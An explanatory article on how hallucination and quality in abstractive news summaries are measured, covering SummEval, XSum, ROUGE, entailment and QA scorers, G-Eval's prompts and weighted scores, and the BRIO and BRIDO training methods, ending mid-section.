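# Measuring Hallucination in Abstractive Summaries with LLM Judges such as G-Eval: Consistency Scores and Overall Quality

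## What hallucination and quality mean for a summary

Automatic summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps its main points. An extractive summariser copies selected sentences from the source. An abstractive summariser writes its own sentences, so it can merge facts from several paragraphs but can also get them wrong. Researchers call wrong or unsupported content hallucination. Human readers can catch it by comparing the summary with the source, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic scorers. Since 2023, many have used a large language model (LLM) as the judge. One widely used method, G-Eval, prompts an LLM to rate a summary for consistency with its source and, separately, for coherence, fluency and relevance.

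Summaries range continuously from pure copying to pure rewording. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measures abstractiveness as a percentage that rises as a summary shares fewer word sequences with its source. It gives three generated summaries of a newspaper article about a panda cub, which score 46, 67 and 80 per cent. The two less abstractive summaries are correct. The article reports that the cub made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream, but the most abstractive summary says that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

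### Hallucination

Hallucination is any content in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support, even if it is true. Suppose a news article reads, "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday and Tuesday while workers repair a lift. Visitors with tickets for those days will get their money back." A summariser produces, "The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, will close for a week while workers repair a lift. Tour operators have complained." This summary contains three hallucinations. The article contradicts "a week", since it gives two days. It does not mention tour operators, so the complaint is unsupported. The completion date is correct, but it is not in the article. Paraphrases and anything that follows from the article are not hallucinations, so a summary could replace "Monday and Tuesday" with "two days".

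Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. One system in their study, summarising an article about the race for London mayor, called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. The article mentions Khan and a mayor, but Khan was a candidate and the mayor was Boris Johnson. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, like the date and the complaint in the Eiffel Tower example. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions if they improve the summary, as background knowledge might in a sports report. But few additions in their study would qualify, because their annotators, who could consult Wikipedia and Google, found over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations to be false. The stricter definition is also more practical,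 because a judge needs only the article to apply it.

Consistency is the degree to which the source supports the claims in a summary. Many papers call this faithfulness or factuality. The term "factuality" can mislead, since a summary can be perfectly consistent with a mistaken article and repeat its mistake.

### The other qualities of a summary

G-Eval's prompts take their definitions almost word for word from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). Fabbri and colleagues took 100 news articles, collected summaries of each from 16 models, and asked three experts and five crowd workers to rate all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Coherence is whether the summary's sentences build on each other or only list related information. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting. Relevance is the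 selection of important content, and raters were told to mark down repetition and excess detail.

Relevance therefore combines omitting important content and including unimportant content in one rating. Two separate measures are completeness, the share of the source's key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness, the share of the summary devoted to key facts. If the Eiffel Tower article has four key facts (the closure, the days, the reason and the refunds), the summary "The Eiffel Tower will close on Monday and Tuesday" covers two, so its completeness is 50 per cent. Its conciseness is 100 per cent because it contains nothing else.

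That summary is also fully consistent, and so is "The Eiffel Tower has a lift", which is useless as a summary. Consistency ratings penalise false or unsupported statements, but not omissions, clumsy sentences or bad order. In SummEval, the experts gave one summary about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover 5.0 for consistency but 1.7 for fluency; one of its sentences ends with the word "camera" three times in a row. Another summary of the same article got 4.7 for fluency but only 2.0 for consistency.

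Researchers often combine such ratings into an overall quality score, which may be an average, a weighted composite or a win rate in paired comparisons. The simple average is 3.6 for the stammering summary and 3.3 for the inaccurate one, so the two look similar although their faults are opposite.

Consistency and coherence scores can also diverge for whole systems. In SummEval, BanditSum, an extractive system that copies sentences from the source, averaged 4.99 for consistency but 3.28 for coherence. GPT-2, an early language model that wrote its summaries without training on the task, scored higher for coherence (3.63) and far lower for consistency (3.40). Copied summaries can still mislead the reader. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) catalogues their errors, including errors of coreference, as when a copied "he" seems to refer to the wrong person because the summary omits the sentence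 naming the right one.

### Two news datasets and their reference summaries

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from two datasets that pair news articles with reference summaries, which are written by humans and serve as model answers. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles, and its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that accompanied them. Researchers adapted it from a question-answering dataset. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, and its reference summaries are the articles' introductory sentences, which were removed from the text. XSum references share much less wording with their articles. They score 88 per cent on the scale that Dreyer and colleagues use, where higher means less shared wording, against 60 per cent for CNN/DailyMail.

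Neither kind of reference was written as a summary of the text it is paired with. An opening sentence introduces facts that the rest of the story does not repeat. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, found that XSum references often contain details, such as first names, that are missing from the remaining article, and they put the sentence back in the article before asking people to judge consistency. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references for 500 XSum articles. In 76.9 per cent of the references, all three marked at least one word as hallucinated, nearly always as extrinsic. The rates for the four summarisation systems in the study ranged from 73.1 to 79.3 per cent, so the human-written references were about as prone to hallucination, by this definition, as the systems' summaries.

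The CNN/DailyMail highlights have a milder version of the same defect. In SummEval, the experts rated the references 4.47 for consistency, against 4.98 for a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Some references contain links and teasers for other stories, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news". Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, a method for training summarisers to hallucinate less, note that the highlights of some opinion pieces open with the author's name, which is not in the article's text.

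These flaws affect the summarisers as well as their evaluation, because a model trained to imitate the references learns to add unsupported information. The same can happen without training. The web essay *Evaluation & Hallucination Detection for Abstractive Summaries* cites a 2023 experiment in which adding reference summaries to the prompt as examples cut the consistency of LLM-written XSum summaries from 0.97 to 0.77.

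### Three older ways of scoring a summary

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words that a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. The basic score is the number of matches divided by the number of words or pairs in the reference, though papers usually report a version that also accounts for the summary's length. A summary can score highly even if it contradicts the reference. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation. If the plain sentence is the reference, the negated one contains all seven of its words and five of its six word pairs, so its basic ROUGE-1 is 1.0 and its basic ROUGE-2 is 0.83. ROUGE also does not use the source, so repeating a hallucination from the reference raises a summary's score.

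Entailment models check a summary against its source. Given two passages, such a model estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary claims that the Knicks beat the Bucks. The model compares the summary with each source sentence, finds support of 0.03 and 0.08, and keeps the higher figure. For a longer summary, the scorer repeats this for each summary sentence and averages the results. It works sentence by sentence because entailment models are less reliable when the first passage is a whole document. Maynez and colleagues point out that the method is also easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence.

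Question-answering scorers, of which QAFactEval is a leading example, check a summary by comparing answers drawn from it with answers found in the source. The program picks noun phrases from the summary, here "the Bucks", and generates a question that each phrase answers, here "Who did the Knicks beat?" It discards any question that cannot be answered from the summary. A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the source and returns "the Rockets". Another model, trained on human judgements of answers, rates how well the two answers match, in this case at 0.20. A question that cannot be answered from the source scores zero, and the final score is the average over all questions. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) found that these scorers locate errors extremely poorly, although in principle the failed questions should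 show where an error lies. A study with human-level questions suggested that stronger models alone would not fix this.

### Correlation with human ratings

To find out whether a scorer is any good, researchers compare its output with human ratings of the same summaries and report a correlation. Three measures are in common use. All run from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement), but they can give quite different figures for the same data. Take five summaries with these invented scores:

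| Summary | Human rating | Scorer's output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 |
| C | 3 | 0.13 |
| D | 4 | 0.12 |
| E | 5 | 0.90 |

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. For each summary, we multiply the human rating's deviation from its average by the scorer's deviation from its average. We then sum these products and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, which gives 0.72 here. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw values. The scorer ranks the summaries 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 where people rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which gives 0.90. Kendall's tau compares the order of pairs. Of the ten pairs that five summaries make, the scorer orders nine as people do and reverses one, C and D, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

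Pearson is the lowest of the three here because the scorer's output jumps at E. If E had received 0.14 instead of 0.90, Pearson would rise to 0.90 and the other two would not change. Tied scores, which are common when a judge answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5, complicate the pair count. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties.

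A figure from one measure therefore can't be used to infer a figure from another. *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) reports that FactCC, an entailment scorer, has correlations of 0.42 (Pearson), 0.48 (Spearman) and 0.38 (Kendall) with one set of human consistency labels for CNN/DailyMail summaries.

The unit of comparison matters even more. A system-level correlation compares the average scores of whole summarisers, and a summary-level correlation compares individual summaries. For ROUGE-1 and consistency on SummEval, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues report a system-level Kendall of 0.53, while Shen and colleagues report 0.12 at the summary level. The set-ups also differ in other ways (the SummEval figure uses eleven references per article and includes extractive systems), but averaging over 100 articles removes a lot of noise, so a scorer can be good enough to rank systems and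 still be a poor guide to individual summaries.

Summary-level results for the older scorers vary widely by dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, the question-answering scorer that Wang and colleagues built had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human consistency judgements, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. On the more abstractive XSum, the correlations were 0.17 for their scorer and 0.09 for ROUGE-2. Maynez and colleagues, also using XSum, found a Spearman correlation of 0.43 for entailment, at most 0.20 for ROUGE, and 0.04 for their own question-answering scorer.

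### Why the scorers favour copied text

The drop on XSum occurs partly because question answering works best when the summary and source use the same words. Wang and colleagues note that a document used as its own summary would get the best possible score, because it yields identical answers to every question. Each step of the method also favours partial copying. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues tried several question generators and got the best results from the one that stayed closest to the summary's wording. About 20 per cent of the words in its questions were new, compared with 47 per cent for the generator that introduced the most new words.

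One of their examples shows why. A summary correctly reports that the pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's selection for the England football squad. A clumsy question that reuses most of the summary's words gets the answer "Townsend's call-up" from the article, which matches perfectly and scores 1.00. A more natural question, "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", gets the answer that Townsend "shouldn't have been in the squad", which is equally correct but scores 0.30 because the wording differs. Abstractive summaries often create this kind of mismatch, even when they are accurate.

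Lee and colleagues attribute the scores in their own comparison on CNN/DailyMail to this bias. For summaries by BART, which copies heavily on that dataset, QAFactEval could answer 97 per cent of its questions from the article, compared with 85 per cent for the reference summaries. Hallucinations in the reference summaries account for some of the gap, but the comparison cannot show how much.

Entailment scorers have the same weakness, and the evidence for it is more direct. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two of them, FactCC and DAE, with a crude measure of copying called density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. On the SummEval ratings, both scorers correlated more strongly with density than with human consistency scores. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.36 for FactCC,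 and 0.76 and 0.38 for DAE.

Copying tends to go with consistency, so a scorer of this kind can seem accurate on a mixed set of systems. Durmus and colleagues tested how often scorers could pick which of two systems people had rated as more consistent. DAE was right for 80 per cent of pairs and density alone for 81 per cent. They then kept only the systems that copied little and still had high human ratings for consistency, a group that included the best abstractive summarisers of the time. Within that group, both entailment scorers were right for about 38 per cent of pairs, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A new scorer they trained to disregard density reached 59 per cent.

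## How G-Eval scores a summary

Entailment and question-answering scorers rely on models with one narrow skill each, and those skills favour copied text. G-Eval instead asks a general-purpose LLM to make the whole judgement, using written instructions much like those a human rater would get. Liu, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *G-EVAL* (2023). It takes the article, the summary and a prompt (the text that instructs the LLM), and returns one number for one quality. It needs no reference summary. Rating all four of SummEval's qualities takes four runs, each with a different prompt.

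### The prompt and the evaluation steps

The prompt opens with a description of the task, in which the LLM receives one summary of a news article and rates it on one metric. Some of the wording, such as a request to keep "this document open while reviewing", suits people better than machines.

The criterion comes next, with a name, a scale and a definition. Coherence is scored from 1 to 5, and its definition contrasts a summary that builds from sentence to sentence with "a heap of related information".

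Liu and colleagues then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the LLM continue the text. It writes a short numbered list of instructions for applying the criterion. For coherence, the list has three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, checking whether it covers those points and presents them in a clear and logical order.
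3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues call G-Eval's use of LLM-written evaluation steps automatic chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought usually means that a model reasons in writing about a specific case before answering. In G-Eval, the LLM writes the steps before it sees any summary, and the same steps go into the prompt for every summary. The judge does not write out its reasoning about individual summaries.

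Letting the LLM write the steps saves a researcher from designing them by hand, but the steps need checking. The second coherence step includes coverage of key points, which is a matter of relevance, so a summary that omits something important can lose marks for coherence too. The third step in the paper's diagram of the method is also wrong, with a scale of 1 to 10 on which 5 is the highest score, though the appendix has the correct range.

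### The form and the weighted score

After the steps, the prompt contains the article, the summary and a form. The form has the heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and a line such as "- Coherence:", which the LLM completes with a number.

The simplest procedure would be to record that number. G-Eval uses more of what the LLM computes. An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a digit. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the digits 1 to 5. G-Eval multiplies each possible score s by its probability p(s) and adds up the results:

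score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

In 2023 GPT-4's token probabilities were not available, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by collecting 20 answers to the same prompt. They set the temperature, which controls how random the LLM's choices are, to 1, so that the LLM would pick each token as often as its probability implies. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, so 20 answers would be no more informative than one.

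Suppose the 20 answers for one summary are two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s. The estimated probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2, the same as the plain average of the 20 answers (84 / 20). This score is only an estimate. If 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 were the LLM's exact probabilities, the average of 20 answers would have a standard error of about 0.13, so a gap of 0.1 between two summaries could easily be due to chance.

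The weighting addresses two faults in plain whole-number ratings. First, one digit often dominates. On a 1-to-5 scale, a judge may give almost every summary a 3, and scores that barely vary cannot correlate well with human ratings. Second, LLMs tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties. Weighting helps when two summaries have the same most common rating but the judge's probabilities differ. If a second summary receives six 3s, twelve 4s and two 5s, its most common rating is 4, like the first summary's, but its weighted score is 3.8.

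### The consistency and fluency prompts

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, reprint the consistency prompt that Liu and colleagues released. The prompt defines consistency, scored from 1 to 5, as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source", and specifies that a consistent summary contains only statements that the source entails. It still includes a sentence from SummEval's account of its human ratings, about annotators also having to penalise hallucinated facts. The steps are to identify the article's main facts and details, check the summary for "factual errors that are not supported by the article", and assign a score.

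The criterion and the steps differ slightly on true facts that the source does not contain. In the Eiffel Tower example, the summary gives the completion date of 1889, which is not in the article. The date counts against the summary under the criterion because the source does not entail it, but a judge following the steps could decide that the date is correct and therefore not a factual error.

The scale also doesn't define its five points. If a summary has nine correct statements and one invented detail, a judge that weighs the error against the rest might give it a 4, while a judge that treats any invention as serious might give it a 2. The prompt doesn't specify which score is right, so the meaning of a 4 depends on the LLM.

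The fluency prompt describes each point on its scale, which has only three. OpenAI's *How to evaluate a summarization task*, a tutorial based on G-Eval, prints the prompt in full. Fluency covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. A score of 1 means many errors that make the summary hard to understand or unnatural, 2 means some errors that leave the main points comprehensible, and 3 means few or no errors. SummEval's raters used a 1-to-5 scale and a different definition, a mismatch that Chiang and Lee criticise. Most summaries by current LLMs contain few grammatical errors, so the top score is easy to reach.

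The shorter fluency scale can lower an overall quality score calculated by averaging the four ratings. In the tutorial, GPT-4 rates two summaries of a statement of OpenAI's mission. One gets the highest possible marks, 5 for coherence, consistency and relevance and 3 for fluency, but its average is 4.5. The other, which contains phrases like "totally avoiding harmful stuff", gets 3, 5, 4 and 2 in the same order, an average of 3.5. Stretching the fluency scale to run from 1 to 5 raises the averages to 5 and 3.75.

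Versions of the fluency prompt also differ in whether they include the source article. OpenAI's template includes it for every quality. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out for fluency, because SummEval defines fluency as a property of the summary alone. Without the article, a judge cannot lower a summary's fluency score for contradicting it.

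### A yes/no question for hallucination

Liu and colleagues also ran a separate hallucination test on QAGS, a set of human consistency judgements that Wang and colleagues collected for CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. The prompt for this test contains the article and the summary and ends with the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" It has no evaluation steps and does not use the 1-to-5 consistency scale.

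With a yes/no question, the LLM only has to detect whether a summary contains any error, whereas a rating also requires it to decide how bad the errors are. When there are only two possible answers, G-Eval's weighted score is just the probability of "no". If 17 of 20 answers are "no", the summary scores 0.85, which measures how sure the judge is that the summary has no errors. A summary with one glaring error and a summary with six would both score close to 0.

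Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT with both a rating scale and yes-or-no questions. On SummEval, it rated four qualities of each summary from 1 to 5 in a single prompt, and its consistency ratings had a summary-level Spearman correlation of 0.435 with the experts' ratings. On QAGS, it judged whether the article supported a given sentence, and its answers matched the human labels for 85 per cent of the CNN/DailyMail sentences and 76 per cent of the XSum sentences. A correlation and a rate of agreement are not comparable, and the datasets differ, so good results with one method are weak evidence for the other.

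### Results in 2023

On SummEval, Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with older scorers by summary-level correlation. For each of the 100 articles, they correlated a scorer's output with the human ratings across the article's 16 summaries, then averaged the results. The table gives the Spearman correlations they reported. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is under the language model BART, given the article. UniEval uses a smaller trained model to answer a question about each quality. GPTScore uses a GPT model, as G-Eval does, but its score is the probability that the model assigns to the summary's own words.

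| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
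| GPT-4 without the weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.438 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4 without the steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.403 | 0.538 | 0.500 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest correlation for every quality. It led UniEval by 0.121 for relevance and 0.061 for consistency, but by less than 0.01 for coherence and fluency. The square of its consistency correlation, 0.507, is about 0.26, so the judge's ranking accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the human ranking. The published average of 0.514 seems slightly off, because the four correlations average 0.523. Later attempts to reproduce the results, including *AllSummedUp* (2025), found further discrepancies.

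On QAGS, with the yes/no question, GPT-4 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.685 for CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.537 for XSum summaries. Its lead was larger on XSum, which is more abstractive. UniEval reached 0.488 there, and BARTScore fell to 0.159 from 0.680 on CNN/DailyMail. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 was marginally ahead by Spearman, but its Pearson correlation was 0.631, behind UniEval (0.682) and BARTScore (0.735).

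GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4, with Spearman correlations of 0.516 and 0.406 on the two parts of QAGS. Yet it nearly matched GPT-4 on a set of human ratings of chatbot replies, averaging 0.585 against 0.588. Liu and colleagues concluded that judging consistency is especially sensitive to the LLM's ability. This makes it risky to assume their figures hold for a cheaper judge.

These results are from 2023, for two models that have long since been superseded. The paper's evidence for the 1-to-5 consistency rating comes only from SummEval, whose CNN/DailyMail summaries tend to copy heavily from the source articles. The good result on XSum came from the yes/no question.

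### What the steps and the weighting contributed

The last two rows of the table come from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to measure its contribution. Removing the evaluation steps lowered GPT-4's average from 0.514 to 0.500. The largest loss was in fluency, from 0.455 to 0.403, though Chiang and Lee found that the fluency results in the released data came from a run without the steps. Removing the weighting lowered GPT-4's average to 0.502 and had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, whose average fell from 0.401 to 0.346.

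The steps and the weighting made little difference for consistency. The steps raised GPT-4's correlation by 0.014 and the weighting by 0.006, while moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it by 0.121. Most of the method's accuracy on consistency therefore came from using a strong LLM with a definition of the criterion, and dropping the steps or the weighting probably lowers accuracy only slightly.

GPT-4's average Kendall's tau was 0.418 with the weighting and 0.446 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which tau counts as neither right nor wrong. Suppose that, out of ten pairs of summaries, a judge's whole-number ratings order six pairs as people do, reverse two and tie two, and that the human ratings have no ties. The variant of tau that corrects for ties gives (6 − 2)/√(8 × 10) = 0.45. If the weighting then breaks one tie correctly and the other wrongly, tau falls to (7 −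 3)/10 = 0.40, even though the judge orders the other eight pairs as well as before. The fall in tau is therefore poor evidence that weighting does harm, but it suggests that the decimals carry much less information than the whole digits.

The wording of the prompts can matter more than either part. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes a version of G-Eval with more general prompts and a better program for reading the scores. With GPT-4, its average correlation on SummEval was 0.516, almost the same as the original's, but the correlation for fluency rose from 0.455 to 0.540 and the one for coherence fell from 0.582 to 0.514. Consistency changed little, from 0.507 to 0.522. With a variant of GPT-4 that accepts longer inputs, the same prompts averaged 0.496.

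### A preference for machine-written summaries

Liu and colleagues also tested whether G-Eval favours text written by LLMs. They used an existing dataset in which freelance writers had summarised news articles and annotators had compared each summary with one by GPT-3.5. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or rated the two equally good, and then scored all the summaries with GPT-4.

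The scores followed human preferences to some extent, since human-written summaries scored higher in the group where annotators preferred them than in the group where they did not. But GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, even where annotators preferred the human-written ones. The differences were small, with all six averages between 3.75 and 4 on the 5-point scale.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's summaries over human ones. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. The annotators hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second is that GPT-4 may share criteria for quality with GPT-3.5 and so score its summaries higher. The low agreement weakens the test considerably. If the human preferences are close to random, another annotator would have disagreed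 on many of the pairs where people preferred the human summary, and a judge could favour GPT-3.5 on those pairs without being biased. The experiment also cannot separate a preference for machine-written text from a preference for some feature that such text tends to have. Liu and colleagues call the study preliminary.

G-Eval warns about using such scores as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a summariser generates text, a judge scores it, and the training program adjusts the summariser to make high-scoring text more likely. If the judge has a quirk, the summariser learns to satisfy it, and its summaries may fit the judge's criteria better than those of human readers. The same judge would then give the trained summariser higher scores even if its summaries had not improved.

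Using related models in training and evaluation raises a similar worry. *Fine-Tuning Qwen 2.5 3B for Realistic Movie Dialogue Generation* (2025) used GPT-4o models in both and acknowledges that this could have inflated the scores. The first judge tried was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, but it was too slow and expensive for the 24,000 evaluations, so GPT-4o mini replaced it.

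### Running G-Eval in 2025 and 2026

G-Eval has become a general method for scoring any text against any criterion, and most users run it through software packages. One of these is the open-source package DeepEval, whose *G-Eval* documentation page reports more than 10 million G-Eval scores a day. DeepEval's default judge is GPT-5.4. Users can supply a criterion and let the LLM write the evaluation steps, or write the steps themselves. DeepEval's developers recommend fixed steps for reproducible scores, because generating new steps for every run slightly changes the prompt each time.

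If an LLM reveals its token probabilities, the software can calculate the weighted score from a single answer. The probabilities of the five digits rarely add up to 1, because the LLM might start its answer with something else, so the software first divides each one by their total. Suppose that 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.09, 0.54 and 0.27, and that other tokens share the remaining 0.10. Dividing by 0.90 gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the score is again 4.2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this version, then divides the score by 5 to give 0.84. On this scale the worst possible summary scores 0.2.

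Dividing each score's probability by the total can hide a serious failure. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the original G-Eval prompt, which ends with a colon and no space. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the digits 1 to 5 together held only about 1/80,000 of the probability. A program that rescales these probabilities still returns a normal-looking score, although it rests on answers the model was almost certain not to give. Putting a space before each digit raised the total to 0.99, but in all seven models the paper tested, the five options then began with the same token, the space. A program that reads only the first token therefore gives the five options equal probability and every summary the same score.

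The fix was to put the space in the prompt and score each option in full, which raised some correlations with human ratings and lowered others. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, and treating a total below half as a warning sign. In another of their tests, though, the rescaled probabilities still ranked a model's answers well despite a low total.

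Haldar and colleagues also read the probabilities of the five digits from open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, but they round the weighted score to the nearest whole number. Rounding brings back the ties that the weighting removed, so the summaries that scored 4.2 and 3.8 earlier would both get a 4.

Many current LLMs do not provide token probabilities. Comet's *G-Eval* page, which documents the Opik evaluation package, warns that newer GPT-5 models and models from other providers may not supply them, and that switching models can change scores. By default, Opik asks GPT-5 nano for a whole number from 0 to 10, computes a weighted score from the 20 most probable tokens and divides it by 10.

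When a judge doesn't provide probabilities, they can be estimated by running it repeatedly, as Liu and colleagues did in 2023. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) reports running the judge 20 times at a temperature of 1. This is expensive, because rating four qualities takes 80 answers per summary, or 128,000 for a dataset the size of SummEval. The temperature also affects the score. Microsoft's page gives it as 2, which flattens the probabilities. For the summary with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, a temperature of 2 would change them to about 0.19, 0.47 and 0.33 and lower the score from 4.20 to 4.14, even if no other digit gained any probability.

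The cheaper alternative is to use a single answer as the score, as OpenAI's tutorial does with GPT-4 at a temperature of 0. In the documentation of Kiln AI, another evaluation package, "G-Eval" refers only to the weighted version, and the unweighted one is called "LLM as Judge". By that definition, the tutorial's scores are not G-Eval scores, although its prompts are nearly identical to the original ones.

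Some versions also drop the rule that the judge must answer with a score only. The judge in *AXIS* (2025), a system for explaining anomalies in time series, writes up to 500 words of analysis before giving a score from 1 to 5, which the software then weights by token probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the analysis the judge has just written, so they show how uncertain the score is given that analysis, but not whether a second attempt would produce a different analysis and score.

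The criteria vary too. *PIE* (2025) reuses the 2023 prompts, including the three-point fluency scale. *ctELM* (2026), which generates text about clinical trials, uses its own criteria and steps for consistency and fluency in DeepEval. It reports 31 per cent higher consistency and 317 per cent higher fluency than the best baseline. Percentages like these depend on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 4 on a 1-to-5 scale is an increase of 100 per cent, but on a 0-to-4 scale the same rise would be from 1 to 3, or 200 per cent.

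Even with the weighting, one digit still tends to dominate. To stop scores from clustering in the middle of the scale, DeepEval's documentation suggests describing what each band of a 0-to-10 scale means, or replacing the scale with a strict choice between 0 and 1.

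## The view that consistency can improve at no cost to quality

Some researchers think a summariser can learn to hallucinate less without getting worse at anything else. This is plausible because many hallucinations are small errors in otherwise good summaries. In the Eiffel Tower example, replacing "a week" with "two days" removes a hallucination and barely affects the summary's length, order or choice of facts. Papers usually support this view by reporting that the consistency score rose and the overall quality score did not fall.

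In February 2025, Samsung Research published BRIDO, a training method adapted from an earlier one called BRIO. Lee and colleagues report that BRIDO raised G-Eval's consistency rating on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and that the average of G-Eval's four ratings also rose. They also explain why the method should reduce hallucinations.

### BRIO and the contrastive loss

*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses exposure bias, a mismatch between how a summariser learns and how it writes. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who introduced G-Eval.) In standard training, the model sees an article and the opening words of its reference summary, and learns to predict the next word of the reference. When it writes its own summary, it continues from the words it has already produced, including any mistakes. Earlier work on machine translation had linked exposure bias to hallucination,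 and Lee and colleagues build on that link.

Standard training also does not teach the model to compare imperfect summaries, because it treats everything except the reference as wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this on BART, a widely used summariser. For each article, they took the best and worst of BART's own candidate summaries, as measured by ROUGE, and checked which one BART assigned the higher probability. It was the better summary only 54.8 per cent of the time, barely more than chance.

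BRIO teaches the model to make this comparison. A trained summariser first writes a set of varied candidates for each article. A program then ranks them by their ROUGE scores against the reference, and further training pushes the model to give higher-ranked candidates higher probabilities. The training signal is a contrastive loss, a penalty that the program computes for each pair of candidates and adds up:

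penalty = max(0, f(lower-ranked) − f(higher-ranked) + margin)

f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a candidate, adjusted for length. Suppose that the higher-ranked candidate has an f of −0.50, the lower-ranked one has −0.45, and the margin is 0.01. The lower-ranked candidate has the higher f, so the penalty is −0.45 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.06. If training raises the higher-ranked candidate's f to −0.44 and leaves the other unchanged, the penalty falls to zero and the pair has no further effect. In BRIO, the margin grows with the distance between the two candidates in the ranking.

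The total loss is the standard loss plus this penalty multiplied by a weight. The standard loss is necessary because a model trained on the contrastive loss alone can rank summaries but can no longer generate them. With both, the model favoured the better candidate 79.6 per cent of the time, and ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 47.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.5 to 49.1 on XSum.

BRIO also changed the summaries in ways that matter for hallucination. BART had learned from the CNN/DailyMail references to write "click here", which appeared in 96 of its test summaries. The BRIO model never wrote it, probably because candidates with that phrase rarely scored well. BRIO also copied less than BART. About 24 per cent of the word pairs in its summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 9 per cent for BART and 49 per cent for the references.

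### BRIDO and the minority idea

Since BRIO ranks candidates by their similarity to the reference, it teaches the model to imitate the references, hallucinations included. Lee and colleagues kept the contrastive loss and changed the ranking. BRIDO, short for "Bringing Democratic Order", scores each candidate mainly by its similarity to the other candidates:

score = (sum of ROUGE with each other candidate + α × ROUGE with the reference) ÷ (N − 1 + α)

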